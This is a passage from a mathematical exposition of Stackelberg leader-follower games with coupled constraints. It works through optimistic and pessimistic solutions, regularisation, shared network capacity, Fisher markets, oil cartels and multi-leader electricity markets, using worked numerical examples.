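This is highest at $x = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where it equals $1 - 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the leader chooses 0.1 and is sure of 0.8, and with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ it chooses 0.01 and is sure of 0.98. The leader now has a best choice that also protects it against a slightly careless follower.

Aboussoror and Loridan prove that solutions exist under this kind of relaxation, and that the leader's value approaches the original one as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Their existence result requires a form of convexity in the follower's problem. Without it, the relaxation can move the jump instead of removing it. Suppose a follower gets $x$ from one option, 0 from a second and less than 0 from anything between them. The relaxation removes the jump at $x = 0$, where the two options tie, but creates one at $x = \varepsilon$, where the second option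 is just barely acceptable and for any higher $x$ isn't. Caruso and colleagues avoid this by allowing only responses that fall short of the follower's best payoff by strictly less than $\varepsilon$.

A limit of such approximate solutions is called a viscosity solution. In the example, it is $x = 0$. Good choices lie near this limit, but the leader should not choose the limit itself.

Another repair changes the follower's payoff slightly so that its best response becomes unique. Tikhonov regularisation does this by subtracting a small multiple of $y^2$. If the follower maximises $xy - y^2/(2\lambda)$ with a large $\lambda$, it chooses the smaller of $\lambda x$ and 1. The leader then does best at $x = 1/\lambda$, where the follower chooses 1. As $\lambda$ grows, this outcome approaches the optimistic solution, $x = 0$ and $y = 1$.

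In other games, the limit may match neither version. In a simplified form of an example from Caruso, Lignola and Morgan, the leader picks $x$ between 0 and 2 and gets $x + y$, while the follower picks $y$ between −1 and 1. The follower is indifferent between all values of $y$ when $x$ is at most 1.75, but wants $y$ as low as possible when $x$ is higher.

| | $x$ | $y$ | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
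| Optimistic | 1.75 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Limit of Tikhonov regularisation | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Pessimistic | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The regularised follower breaks ties by choosing the $y$ closest to zero. Penalising changes from its previous action instead would make an indifferent follower stay where it was. The right repair for a particular game therefore depends on how real followers behave when indifferent.

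### Lower Stackelberg equilibria

The optimistic solution always exists in these games, but a small change in the follower's payoff can sharply change the leader's value. In the last example, subtracting $0.001y$ from the follower's payoff would make it choose $y = -1$ for every $x$, and the leader's optimistic value would drop from 2.75 to 1. Adding $0.001y$ instead would raise the pessimistic value from 1 to about 2.75.

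Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2024), in *Lower Stackelberg equilibria*, study a weaker concept that avoids this problem. A lower Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair $(x, y)$ in which $y$ is a best response to $x$ and the leader gets at least its pessimistic value, the least upper bound of its worst-case payoffs. Such a pair always exists when action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous, because every optimistic equilibrium is one. As changes to a game shrink to zero, any limit of the changed games' lower Stackelberg equilibria is a lower Stackelberg equilibrium of the original game. In the first example, $(0, 1)$ is the only lower Stackelberg equilibrium, although the pessimistic leader has no best choice.

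They prove that these pairs are exactly the outcomes of subgame perfect equilibria. In the second example, the pair $(1, 0.5)$ gives the leader 1.5. The follower can support this pair by planning to respond to 1 with 0.5, and to any other choice with the best response that is worst for the leader. The leader then gets at most 1 by deviating, and the follower always plays a best response.

Stability comes with less precise predictions. In the second example, every pair with $x$ at most 1.75 and $x + y$ at least 1 qualifies, so the leader's payoff can lie anywhere from 1 to 2.75.

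Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2022), in *On construction of subgame perfect Nash equilibria in Stackelberg games*, show how to select one equilibrium by solving a series of slightly changed games. The changes can represent a follower who is a little altruistic or a little spiteful. Taking limits directly can fail, as in the first example, where the follower's response functions in the changed games approach a function that equals $y = 0$ at $x = 0$ and $y = 1$ elsewhere, so the leader again has no best choice. Their method replaces the response at the leader's limiting choice with the limit of the responses actually played, which is 1 here, and this makes $x = 0$ a best choice for the leader.

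### Counting on the wrong equilibrium

Optimism is fairly reasonable with a single follower, because an indifferent follower loses nothing by choosing what the leader prefers. Several followers, though, may have more than one equilibrium among themselves and strongly prefer one of them. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) gives an example with two followers. All three players choose 0 or 1, and the leader loses whatever the followers gain in total. If the followers choose differently, everyone gets 0.

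| | Both followers choose 0 | Both followers choose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses 0 | followers 2 each, leader −4 | followers 3 each, leader −6 |
| Leader chooses 1 | followers 1 each, leader −2 | followers 100 each, leader −200 |

Both columns are follower equilibria whatever the leader does. An optimistic leader chooses 1, expecting a payoff of −2. But the followers get 100 each if they both choose 1 and only 1 each in the other equilibrium, so they both choose 1 and the leader gets −200. A pessimistic leader chooses 0 and gets at least −6. A leader who expected the followers to coordinate on the equilibrium they prefer would also choose 0.

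Li and colleagues argue that the leader should also prepare for approximate equilibria, in which no follower can gain more than a small $\varepsilon$ by changing its action. In another of their examples, two followers choose numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ from zero upward, and each gets

$$s = \frac{a_1 a_2}{(1 + a_1)(1 + a_2)}.$$

The leader chooses $a_0 \ge 0$ and gets $4a_0 - a_0^2 - 2sa_0$. The only exact follower equilibrium is for both to choose 0, because if either chooses a positive number, the other gains by choosing a higher one. A leader who expects this equilibrium chooses 2 and expects a payoff of 4. But if both followers choose 99, each gets about 0.98 and could gain less than 0.01 by choosing a higher number. The leader who chose 2 then gets only about 0.08, whereas choosing 1 guarantees at least 1.

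This gap between exact and approximate equilibria can arise because the followers' choices have no upper limit. If the action sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous, approximate follower equilibria approach exact ones as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, by the limit argument from the radio game.

### Radio followers with strong mutual interference

Power budgets make the set of feasible allocations compact, so an optimistic leader has a best allocation no matter how strong the interference is. A pessimistic leader may not have one if the followers interfere with each other strongly enough to create several equilibria.

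In one example, a leader and two followers, A and B, each have 10 units of power to divide between two bins, and the noise is 1 everywhere. The leader interferes only with B, and only A interferes with the leader, both at half strength. A and B interfere with each other at full strength, so the followers' interference matrix has a norm of exactly 1.

If the leader puts more than 5 units in bin 1, B moves entirely to bin 2, and A, the only follower that hurts the leader, moves entirely to bin 1. If the leader favours bin 2, A and B swap places. Because A follows the leader to whichever bin it uses more, the leader wants to favour one bin as little as possible. Its rate approaches 3.459 bits as its split approaches 5 and 5.

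If the leader allocates exactly 5 to each bin, the followers have infinitely many equilibria. An optimistic leader expects them to use separate bins, which gives it 3.459 bits. A pessimistic leader assumes that each follower will split its power evenly, which gives the leader 2.560 bits. The pessimistic leader therefore gains by moving closer to 5 and 5 but loses if it gets there, so it has no best allocation.

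A best allocation exists again as soon as the interference between A and B drops below full strength. At a strength of 0.9, the leader does best by putting 6.9 units in one bin, which gives it 2.94 bits. At 0.99, the best amount in that bin is about 5.2 units, which gives it 3.41 bits.

The pessimist's fear can be justified even though the followers also do better in separate bins. If both followers start with an even split and the leader splits evenly too, each follower is already best-responding, so myopic followers stay there. If the leader puts 5.1 units in bin 1, the followers separate, but slowly. When A and B take turns adjusting, B moves only 0.05 units per round and takes 100 rounds to leave bin 1. With 6 units there, B leaves in 10 rounds, but the leader ends up with 3.32 bits instead of 3.45.

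## Users of a link with limited capacity

Two users of the same network link share one capacity limit, as the flatmates share their hot-water tank, whereas each transmitter in the radio game had its own power budget.

Suppose the link has a capacity of 1.5, and a user who sends data at rate $x$ gets a payoff of $2\sqrt{x} - x$, the value of the data minus the cost of sending it. This is highest at $x = 1$, where it equals 1. Together the users would like to send 2, which is more than the link can carry. User 1's best response is

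$$BR_1(x_2) = \min(1,\; 1.5 - x_2),$$

and user 2's has the same form.

The link is full at every equilibrium, because if it had spare room, at least one user would be sending less than 1 and would want to send more. On a full link nobody can send more, and a user who sends at most 1 doesn't want to send less. The generalized Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the splits that give each user between 0.5 and 1.

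Which equilibrium myopic users reach depends on where they start and who adjusts first. If both start at 0.6 and user 1 moves first, user 1 rises to 0.9 and user 2 stays at 0.6. On an idle link, the first user to move takes 1. If both move at once, they try to send 2 in total, which is more than the link can carry, and it fails. In *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, Goktas and Greenwald (2021) call it "arguably unreasonable" to assume that players move simultaneously and still respect limits that depend on each other's moves.

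### Choosing one equilibrium with a price

The equilibria differ in how much each user would gain from extra capacity. The marginal value of capacity to a user sending at rate $x$ is $1/\sqrt{x} - 1$, which is the Lagrange multiplier on that user's capacity constraint.

| Rates (user 1, user 2) | Payoffs | Marginal value of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.914 | 0, 0.414 |
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.997, 0.949 | 0.054, 0.291 |
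| 0.75, 0.75 | 0.982, 0.982 | 0.155, 0.155 |

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, defined normalised equilibria as those in which the players' multipliers are in a fixed proportion, set by a positive weight for each player. With equal weights the multipliers must be equal, which leaves only the equal split. The split of 0.9 and 0.6 requires user 1's weight to be about 5.4 times user 2's. No positive weights produce the split of 1 and 0.5, because extra capacity at that split has value only to user 2.

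The common multiplier works as a price. If the network charged 0.155 per unit and set no limit, each user would choose 0.75 and the link would be exactly full. The equal split also gives the users the highest total payoff, 1.964, compared with 1.914 at the most unequal equilibrium. This is because neither user's payoff depends on the other's rate. In other games, a normalised equilibrium can be inefficient.

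Rosen proved that concave games with coupled constraints have an equilibrium and that, under a stronger concavity condition, it is unique for each set of weights. *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* shows that such a game reduces to a classical one without coupling. In *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan connect a normalised equilibrium to the Kelly mechanism, which divides network capacity among users who bid for it.

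Finding the right price still requires coordination. The algorithms in Flam and Ruszczynski's *Finding Normalized Equilibrium in Convex-Concave Games* (2008) leave most decisions to the individual players, but the players must coordinate repeatedly because somebody has to enforce the common limit.

### What a leader takes

A leader on the link sends at rate 1, and the follower uses the remaining 0.5. This outcome is one of the generalized Nash equilibria, so leadership only determines which equilibrium the players reach. Compared with the equal split, the leader gains 0.018 and the follower loses 0.068.

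A user cares only about its own rate, so the second term in the leader's first-order condition is zero. A user can be kept from its preferred rate only if the other has already taken the capacity, which can't happen to a user who claims its share first. Foresight about the follower's response gives the leader no further benefit.

Leading is much more powerful when the players share a limit and also affect each other's payoffs. Suppose the two firms from the output duopoly ship their product through one pipeline that can carry 7.5 units. Without that limit, they would produce 8 units in total at the Cournot equilibrium, so they fill the pipeline. At the generalized Nash equilibria, each firm ships between 3 and 4.5 units at a price of 4.5, and neither earns more than 20.25.

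If firm 1 leads and ships at least 3 units, firm 2 fills the remaining space. The price then stays at 4.5 however much firm 1 ships, so firm 1 does best by taking the whole pipeline. It earns 33.75, compared with 18 when it led without a capacity limit, and firm 2 earns nothing.

This outcome is not a generalized Nash equilibrium, because if firm 2 kept shipping nothing, firm 1 could earn more (36) by cutting back to 6 units. But firm 2 would then ship the 1.5 units that this frees up, and firm 1 would earn only 27. Under the capacity limit, each unit that firm 1 ships reduces firm 2's shipments by one unit, compared with half a unit in the original duopoly.

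### Three ways a limit can cause trouble

The leader has a best choice for both the link and the pipeline. With other coupled constraints, the leader may not have one, even if the follower has exactly one best response to each of the leader's choices.

A leader may have no best choice if some of its options leave the follower without a feasible one. Suppose a leader chooses the share $x$ of a pump's flow, from 0 to 1, that a follower receives. The follower must run the pump for $y$ hours to fill a tank, with $xy \ge 1$, and stops as soon as the tank is full, so $y = 1/x$. The leader wants to give away as little as possible. With a share of zero, the follower could never fill the tank, but it could still do so with a smaller share than any positive one the leader picks, so the leader has no best choice.

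A deadline solves this. If the follower has at most 10 hours, the leader gives it a share of 0.1. Similarly, a follower on the link that can't operate below a rate of 0.6 would restrict the leader to 0.9. If both users needed at least 0.8, no split would work and there would be no game to analyse. Dutang (2013), in *Existence Theorems for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, considers this the hardest condition to guarantee in general.

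The follower's options can also change abruptly. Let the leader choose $x$ and the follower choose $y$, both from 0 to 1, subject to $xy \le 0$. At most one of them can then be active, as on a channel that only one transmitter may use at a time. The follower wants $y$ as large as possible. The leader's payoff is $-x - 2y$, so it dislikes transmitting but dislikes the follower's signal more.

| Leader's choice | Follower's options | Follower's response | Leader's payoff |
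|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | any $y$ from 0 to 1 | $y = 1$ | $-2$ |
| $x > 0$ | only $y = 0$ | $y = 0$ | $-x$ |

The leader can keep the channel to itself with an arbitrarily weak signal, and a weaker signal is always better as long as it isn't zero. The leader's payoff can therefore get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it, so the leader has no best signal. Unlike in the earlier examples with ties, optimism doesn't help, because the follower is never indifferent. If the players moved simultaneously, there would be an equilibrium at $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. Almost any small signal gives the leader a far higher payoff than that equilibrium.

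The leader may also face a limit that depends on how the follower responds. Suppose two suppliers each choose an amount from 0 to 1, the follower responds to $x$ with $y = \max(0, 1 - 2x)$, and the leader has promised a total of at least 0.8. For $x$ up to 0.5, the total is $1 - x$, which is enough only if $x \le 0.2$. Above 0.5, the follower supplies nothing, so the leader needs $x \ge 0.8$. The leader's permitted choices therefore form two separate intervals, 0 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 1.

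The leader still has a best choice but may have trouble finding it. If it wants to supply as close to 0.4 as possible, its best choice is 0.2, but a search that starts at 0.9 and improves in small steps stops at 0.8, which is twice as far from 0.4. If the leader had promised a total of 1.1, no choice would satisfy the promise, even though the two suppliers could produce 2 between them.

The outcome depends on which player must satisfy the limit. *Cardinality Constraints in Single-Leader-Multi-Follower games* (2024) describes the usual convention for a limit of this kind, which is that the leader has to check that the followers' equilibrium satisfies it, while the followers ignore it. If the follower were responsible for the total of 0.8, it would respond to $x = 0.4$ with 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the leader could have exactly what it wanted.

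### A theorem for one follower

Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the two players' action sets, and let

$$F(a_1) = \{a_2 \in A_2 : g(a_1, a_2) \ge 0\}$$

be the options that the leader's choice $a_1$ leaves the follower. An optimistic leader has a best choice under the following conditions.

- The sets $A_1$ and $A_2$ are compact, and both payoffs and the function $g$ are continuous.
- $F(a_1)$ is never empty and changes continuously with $a_1$.
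- If the leader faces a further limit $G(a_1, a_2) \ge 0$, then $G$ is continuous, and at least one leader choice together with a best response to it satisfies the limit.

*Existence theorems of equilibrium points in Stackelberg games with constraints* (Lucchetti, Mignanego and Pieri, 1986) gave early results of this kind. Goktas and Greenwald point out that these results require the follower's best response to be unique. In that case, the optimistic and pessimistic versions coincide.

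Continuity of $F$ requires two conditions. First, a limit of feasible choices must itself be feasible, which follows from the continuity of $g$. Second, every option the follower has at $a_1$ must be the limit of options it has at nearby leader choices. This second condition is lower semicontinuity again, now applied to all the follower's feasible options and not only its best responses. In the channel example, the first condition holds but the second fails, because $y = 1$ is feasible at $x = 0$ and nothing close to it is feasible at any positive $x$.

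The proof adapts the limit argument from the radio game. It takes leader choices $a^{(n)}$ and best responses $b^{(n)}$ that satisfy the leader's constraint and for which the leader's payoff approaches its least upper bound. By compactness, a subsequence converges to a pair $(a, b)$. This step fails in the pump example because the follower's hours $1/x$ grow without bound as the leader's share shrinks, so no subsequence converges.

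The next step is to show that $b$ is a best response to $a$. It is feasible by the first half of continuity. Now take any other option $z$ in $F(a)$. By the second half, there are options $z^{(n)}$ in $F(a^{(n)})$ that approach $z$, and because each $b^{(n)}$ is a best response,

$$U_2(a^{(n)}, b^{(n)}) \ge U_2(a^{(n)}, z^{(n)}).$$

In the limit this becomes $U_2(a, b) \ge U_2(a, z)$. The radio proof could use the same $z$ throughout because the leader never removed any of the follower's options. In the channel example, the pairs $(x, 0)$ approach $(0, 0)$, but the follower's best response at $x = 0$ is 1, and no sequence $z^{(n)}$ converges to 1.

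Because the leader's payoff and $G$ are continuous, the pair $(a, b)$ gives the leader the least upper bound and satisfies its own limit. The two suppliers meet the proof's conditions with a promise of 0.8, but with a promise of 1.1 no pair qualifies, so the proof does not apply. The set of permitted choices does not need to be connected.

The step about best responses is essentially Berge's maximum theorem. If a player's payoff is continuous, and its set of options is compact, never empty and changes continuously, then its best attainable payoff is continuous. Under the same conditions, its set of best responses is compact, and any limit of best responses is itself a best response.

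### Checking that the options change continuously

The continuity of $g$ is easy to see from a formula, but the lower semicontinuity of $F$ usually isn't. The standard test is the Slater condition, which requires that for every action of the leader, the follower has an action that satisfies every constraint with strict inequality. If $A_2$ is also convex and the functions in $g$ are continuous and concave in the follower's action, then $F$ changes continuously. Dutang proves this for generalized Nash problems, where the same question arises for every player.

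The Slater condition holds on the link unless the leader takes all 1.5 units, because otherwise a follower who sends nothing leaves some capacity unused. When the leader takes all 1.5 units, the condition fails, but the follower's options still shrink smoothly to the single rate 0. The condition is therefore sufficient to prevent jumps in the follower's options, but not necessary. Limits that are linear in both players' actions, like this one, never cause such jumps as long as the follower has some option left.

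The channel example has no room to spare for any $x$, since $-xy$ is never positive. Allowing a little overlap changes that. If the rule is $xy \le 0.01$, the follower chooses the smaller of 1 and $0.01/x$, and for $x \ge 0.01$ the leader gets

$$-x - \frac{0.02}{x}.$$

The leader's payoff is highest at $x \approx 0.141$, where it is about $-0.283$. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the best signal is about 0.014 and the payoff is about $-0.028$. A tolerance on the rule gives the leader a best choice, just as a tolerance for careless followers did in the pessimistic version.

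*On the Equilibrium of a Class of Leader-Follower Games with Decision-Dependent Chance Constraints* (2024) uses a convenient form of the test for games in which the followers' limits must hold with a certain probability. It assumes that each follower has a choice that lies strictly inside its limits, and that the same choice does so whatever the leader decides. The existence proof then shows that the followers' options change continuously.

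Goktas and Greenwald also give a version of their existence theorem that doesn't require slack in the constraints. It assumes instead that the functions in $g$ are jointly quasi-concave in both players' actions, so the set of feasible action pairs is convex when the action sets are convex. This assumption isn't always enough at the boundary of the leader's action set.

The leader may have no best choice even when the feasible pairs form a convex set. For example, suppose the leader picks a spot on a round floor under a tent held up by a single pole at the edge. The follower then picks a height between the floor and the canvas at that spot, and the leader pays the follower that height plus the leader's distance from the pole. The canvas touches the floor everywhere on the edge except at the pole, so the leader pays less and less as it moves along the edge toward the pole. At the pole itself,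 the follower can choose the full height, and the payment jumps up. The version with the Slater condition excludes this case.

### Followers who share a limit among themselves

With several followers, the leader also needs them to have an equilibrium among themselves. Dutang presents a theorem, going back to Arrow and Debreu, that guarantees a generalized Nash equilibrium if the action sets are compact and convex, each player's set of available actions is convex and changes continuously with the others' choices, and each payoff is continuous and quasi-concave in the player's own action. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, so it needs convexity, which was unnecessary with one follower.

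The limit argument also applies once the followers have an equilibrium for each leader choice, but the alternatives $z^{(n)}$ compared with each follower's response must now remain feasible given the choices of both the leader and the other followers. An optimistic leader then has a best choice.

The optimistic assumption matters more here than before, because followers who share a limit typically have many equilibria. Suppose a leader and two followers, A and B, use a link with capacity 1.5. All have the same payoff as before, except that the leader also loses 0.1 for each unit that A sends. If the leader leaves 1 unit of capacity or less, every way of splitting all of it between A and B is an equilibrium for them.

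| How the followers divide the rest | Leader's rate | Follower A's rate | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the leader would like (optimistic) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equally (normalised) | 1.11 | 0.20 | 0.978 |
| As the leader would least like (pessimistic) | 1.23 | 0.27 | 0.961 |

The leader takes more capacity to keep it from A as the division becomes less favourable. B gets half a unit in the optimistic case and nothing in the pessimistic case.

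*Local Stackelberg equilibrium seeking in generalized aggregative games* (Fabiani, Tajeddini and colleagues, 2020) assumes that followers with shared limits reach a normalised equilibrium with equal weights. In an aggregative game, each follower's cost depends on the other followers only through a combined quantity such as their average use. The paper applies this to a fleet of electric vehicles that have to coordinate their charging.

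In this model the leader affects the followers' costs but not their shared limits, so the followers' joint options never change. The pairs of leader choices and follower equilibria therefore form a closed set, as in the radio game. The leader's actions need not be bounded, because Fabiani and colleagues assume that the leader's cost grows without limit as the players' choices grow. The choices with low cost therefore lie within a bounded region, and an optimum exists.

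Their algorithm finds only a local Stackelberg equilibrium, where the leader can't gain by a small change while the followers stay in equilibrium. They note that the leader's feasible choices may form disconnected regions, as they did for the supplier that had to keep a promise, so the search may end in a region that doesn't contain the best choice. To make the problem manageable, the algorithm also lets the followers deviate slightly from their equilibrium conditions. Allowing more deviation lowers the leader's cost but leaves the followers further from equilibrium.

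In *An existence theorem for single leader multi-follower games with direct preference maps*, Chummongkhon, Kumam and Chaipunya (2025) describe each follower by the set of choices it prefers to its current one, instead of by a numerical payoff. The followers are in equilibrium when none of them has a feasible choice it prefers. They prove that an optimistic leader has a best choice if the followers' options and preferences vary continuously with the leader's decision and some further conditions hold.

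Those further conditions are demanding. Any choice a follower prefers must lie at least a fixed distance from its current one. This suits followers who ignore small gains, but not those who keep improving until they reach an exact best response. The leader's decision must also not affect whether a follower has a feasible improvement. Even the two-user link violates this, because a follower sending at 0.6 can improve if the leader sends at 0.75 but not if the leader sends at 1. The theorem assumes only that the leader's set of choices is closed, but its proof needs the set to be compact, since a leader with an unbounded set could keep improving forever.

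### Why order matters in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game without coupled constraints, moving first is no advantage, as in the case of the transmitter facing a hostile opponent.

A coupled constraint can reverse this. In an example from Goktas and Greenwald, one player chooses $x$, the other chooses $y$, and the first pays the second $x^2 + y + 1$. Both numbers must lie between $-1$ and $1$ and satisfy $x + y \le 0$.

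| | $x$ | $y$ | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, either order | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Payer moves first | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Receiver moves first | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Without the constraint, the payer chooses 0, the receiver chooses 1, and the payment is 2, whoever moves first. With the constraint, a payer who moves first and chooses $x$ forces the receiver down to $y = -x$, so the payment is $x^2 - x + 1$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 0.5 directly adds 0.25 to the payment but reduces it by 0.5 by lowering $y$. If the receiver moves first, it chooses 1 and forces the payer to $-1$ instead of its preferred 0. Each player wants to move first because the first choice limits the other player's options.

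The payer's best outcome as leader is not a generalized Nash equilibrium, since with $y$ fixed at $-0.5$ the payer would go back to $x = 0$. If the limit applies to both players, the generalized Nash equilibria are all pairs with $x = -y$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, with payments from 1 to 3. No equilibrium payment can be below 0.75, because the receiver is best-responding to the payer's choice, and the payer could have obtained the same payment by leading with that choice. Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald (2024), in *Convex-Concave Zero-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games*, point out that in general Stackelberg and generalized Nash equilibria need not have any outcome in common.

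In a zero-sum game, all of the follower's best responses give the leader the same payoff, so how the follower breaks ties does not matter, and the optimistic and pessimistic versions coincide.

Coupling also changes how a leader should search for its best choice. In an ordinary zero-sum game, the leader can hold the follower's response fixed and look only at the direct effect of its own choice. The response has no first-order effect on the payment, because the follower has already made the payment as high as it can. Under a binding limit, the follower would like to go further and can't, so moving the limit does affect the payment. In the example, the direct effect of raising $x$ is $2x$, and the slope the leader should use is

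$$2x - 1,$$

where the 1 is the follower's multiplier, the value to it of one more unit of room. A leader that ignores the second term and takes small steps ends up at $x = 0$ and pays 1 instead of 0.75.

Goktas and Greenwald build this correction into two algorithms. Both approximate the Stackelberg equilibrium in polynomial time if the Slater condition holds, the payoff is concave in the follower's action, and the leader's loss after the follower responds is convex in the leader's action. Without that convexity, the problem can be computationally hard even when all the constraints are linear.

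The paper applies the method to Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed budgets divide a fixed supply of goods. An imaginary auctioneer leads by setting prices, which determine what each buyer can afford. In this setting, the algorithm raises the price of any good whose demand exceeds its supply and lowers the others. With a single good in a supply of 1.5 and buyers with budgets of 1 and 0.5, a price of 0.8 leads to a demand of 1.875, so the price rises until it reaches 1. In the paper's experiments, this process converged for all three kinds of buyer preferences tested, including one that its theory doesn't cover.

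### Limits that carry over from one period to the next

If the players share a resource over time, the leader has to leave the follower a feasible choice today and leave enough for both players in later periods. Suppose two users draw on a store of 12 units for five days, and each needs at least 1 unit a day. Together they need 10 units, which leaves 2 to spare, so the leader can take at most 3 on the first day.

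Mohapatra, Reddy and Zaccour (2025), in *Feedback Stackelberg-Nash equilibria in difference games with quasi-hierarchical interactions and inequality constraints*, build this requirement into the players' options. In each period except the last, the leader announces one decision, the follower responds with its own, and both then make a second decision at the same time. For example, a foreign and a local firm might expand their factories one after the other and then compete within their capacity. The first decisions are admissible only if they leave the players a jointly feasible choice in the next period.

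Mohapatra and colleagues work backward from the last period and give sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist when each player's costs separate into parts for the two kinds of decisions. If costs are quadratic and everything else is linear, finding an equilibrium reduces to solving a single large linear complementarity problem, in which each constraint either holds with equality or has a multiplier of zero.

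In those games, the players can adjust their decisions each period to the current situation. In *Open-Loop Stackelberg LQ Difference Games with Coupled-Affine Inequality Constraints*, which includes the example of two senders routing traffic through relays, the leader instead announces its entire plan at the start. That plan must leave the follower with a feasible plan, and the leader's own limits must still hold after the follower responds. These same conditions caused trouble for the pump and the two suppliers.

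For games with linear limits, the paper shows how to turn the leader's problem into one optimisation problem whose best solutions are exactly the Stackelberg equilibria. A linear program can check whether the two players have any feasible pair of plans. The full problem is harder because the leader has to consider the different combinations of the follower's limits that might bind. This method can compute an equilibrium if there is one, but it doesn't prove in general that one exists.

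Random events make the Slater condition harder to check. In *Linear-quadratic Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Games with Affine Constraints* (2024), the limits depend on the state of the system and on both players' decisions. The paper rewrites them to depend on only one player's decisions, which makes it easier to verify that they can be met with room to spare.

For zero-sum games over time, the conditions for an equilibrium to exist are close to those of the one-period theorem. Goktas and colleagues report that one exists if rewards are bounded and continuous in the players' actions, and the follower's set of options is compact, never empty, and changes continuously with the leader's action. They also give an algorithm that learns the equilibrium from observed play. In tests where an agent had to reach a target while avoiding danger, Stackelberg strategies were safer and more successful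 than Nash strategies.

### A cartel and many small producers

Oil producers who drill into the same deposit share a limited supply. In *A cartel-fringe model in a nonrenewable resource economy with many fringe firms*, Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona (2025) study a cartel that leads and a fringe of very many small firms that follow. The fringe firms share a deposit, but the cartel has its own, with lower extraction costs. The cartel therefore can't use up the followers' oil and influences them only through the price.

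Each fringe firm is too small to affect the price or the common stock. It therefore has no reason to save oil for later, since the others would extract whatever it left. It extracts as fast as it can while the price is above its cost and stops when the price falls below that cost.

Earlier models treated the fringe as one firm with no maximum extraction rate. If selling a barrel now is worth more to such a firm than keeping it, the firm has no best response, because it would always want to extract faster. If the two values are equal, any amount is a best response, and the cartel cannot make the fringe choose the amount the cartel is counting on. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona avoid the first problem by limiting each firm's extraction rate, which makes its set of options compact.

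In the usual equilibrium, the cartel and the fringe both extract oil at first. But for some costs and initial stocks, the cartel keeps the price so low that the fringe doesn't extract, or holds back its own oil until the fringe has run out.

The duopoly's price formula, $12 - Q$, shows why either can make sense. Suppose the cartel extracts at no cost, while the fringe pays 4 per unit and can extract at most 3 units per period.

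| | Cartel's output | Price | Cartel's profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both extract | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| Cartel keeps the fringe out | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Fringe has run out | 6 | 6 | 36 |

Keeping the fringe out raises the cartel's profit by more than half, but the cartel uses up its oil almost twice as fast and earns less on each unit. The fringe also keeps its oil and can sell it when the cartel raises its price. A cartel with a large deposit may accept these drawbacks, but a patient cartel with little oil may prefer to let the fringe empty its own deposit first and then sell at 6 or more.

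## Power producers who all try to lead

The oil cartel was the only producer in its market that planned around the others' responses. In an electricity market, several large producers may do this at the same time, because much of the trading takes place a day or more before delivery and a second market settles the differences in real time. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (Kulkarni and Shanbhag, 2012) explains that a firm trading a day ahead has to consider both its rivals in that market and how the real-time market will respond. The followers may be smaller producers, buyers or the grid operator.

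Let $x_i$ be leader $i$'s choice, $x$ the list of all leaders' choices, $S(x)$ the follower equilibrium and $C_i$ leader $i$'s cost, which it wants to be as low as possible. The leaders are in equilibrium at $x^*$ if, for every leader $i$ and every choice $x_i$ open to it,

$$C_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*, S(x^*)) \le C_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*, S(x_i, x_{-i}^*)).$$

Each leader treats the other leaders' choices as fixed, as a Nash player does, but expects the followers to adjust to any change it makes. The leaders here know who leads and who follows, whereas in the duopoly where both firms tried to lead, each wrongly expected the other to follow.

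### Two leaders who never settle

Pang and Fukushima (2005), in *Quasi-variational inequalities, generalized Nash equilibria, and multi-leader-follower games*, show that such a game may have no pure equilibrium even if it is very simple. Two leaders choose $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The follower then chooses $y \ge 0$ to minimise $\tfrac12 y^2 - (1 - x_1 - x_2)y$, so its response is

$$y = \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

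Leader 1's cost is $x_1/2 + y$ and leader 2's is $-x_2/2 - y$. For example, the follower could be a backup plant that brings total supply to 1. Leader 1 pays 1/2 for each unit it supplies and 1 for each unit of backup, while leader 2 earns 1/2 for each unit it supplies and 1 for each unit of backup, perhaps because it owns the plant.

Substituting the follower's response gives leader 1 a cost of $1 - x_2 - x_1/2$ while the total is below 1, and $x_1/2$ from then on. The cost falls until the total reaches 1 and then rises, so leader 1's best response is $x_1 = 1 - x_2$.

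Leader 2's cost is $x_1 - 1 + x_2/2$ while the total is below 1, and $-x_2/2$ after that. The cost rises and then falls as $x_2$ increases, so leader 2's best response is either 0 or 1. Choosing 0 gives it a cost of $x_1 - 1$, and choosing 1 gives it $-1/2$. It therefore prefers 0 when $x_1$ is below 1/2 and 1 when $x_1$ is above 1/2, and is indifferent when $x_1$ is 1/2.

With these best responses, the game has no pure equilibrium. If leader 2 chooses 0, leader 1 chooses 1, and leader 2 then prefers 1. If leader 2 chooses 1, leader 1 chooses 0, and leader 2 then prefers 0. Leader 2 never prefers a value between 0 and 1, so no other cases arise.

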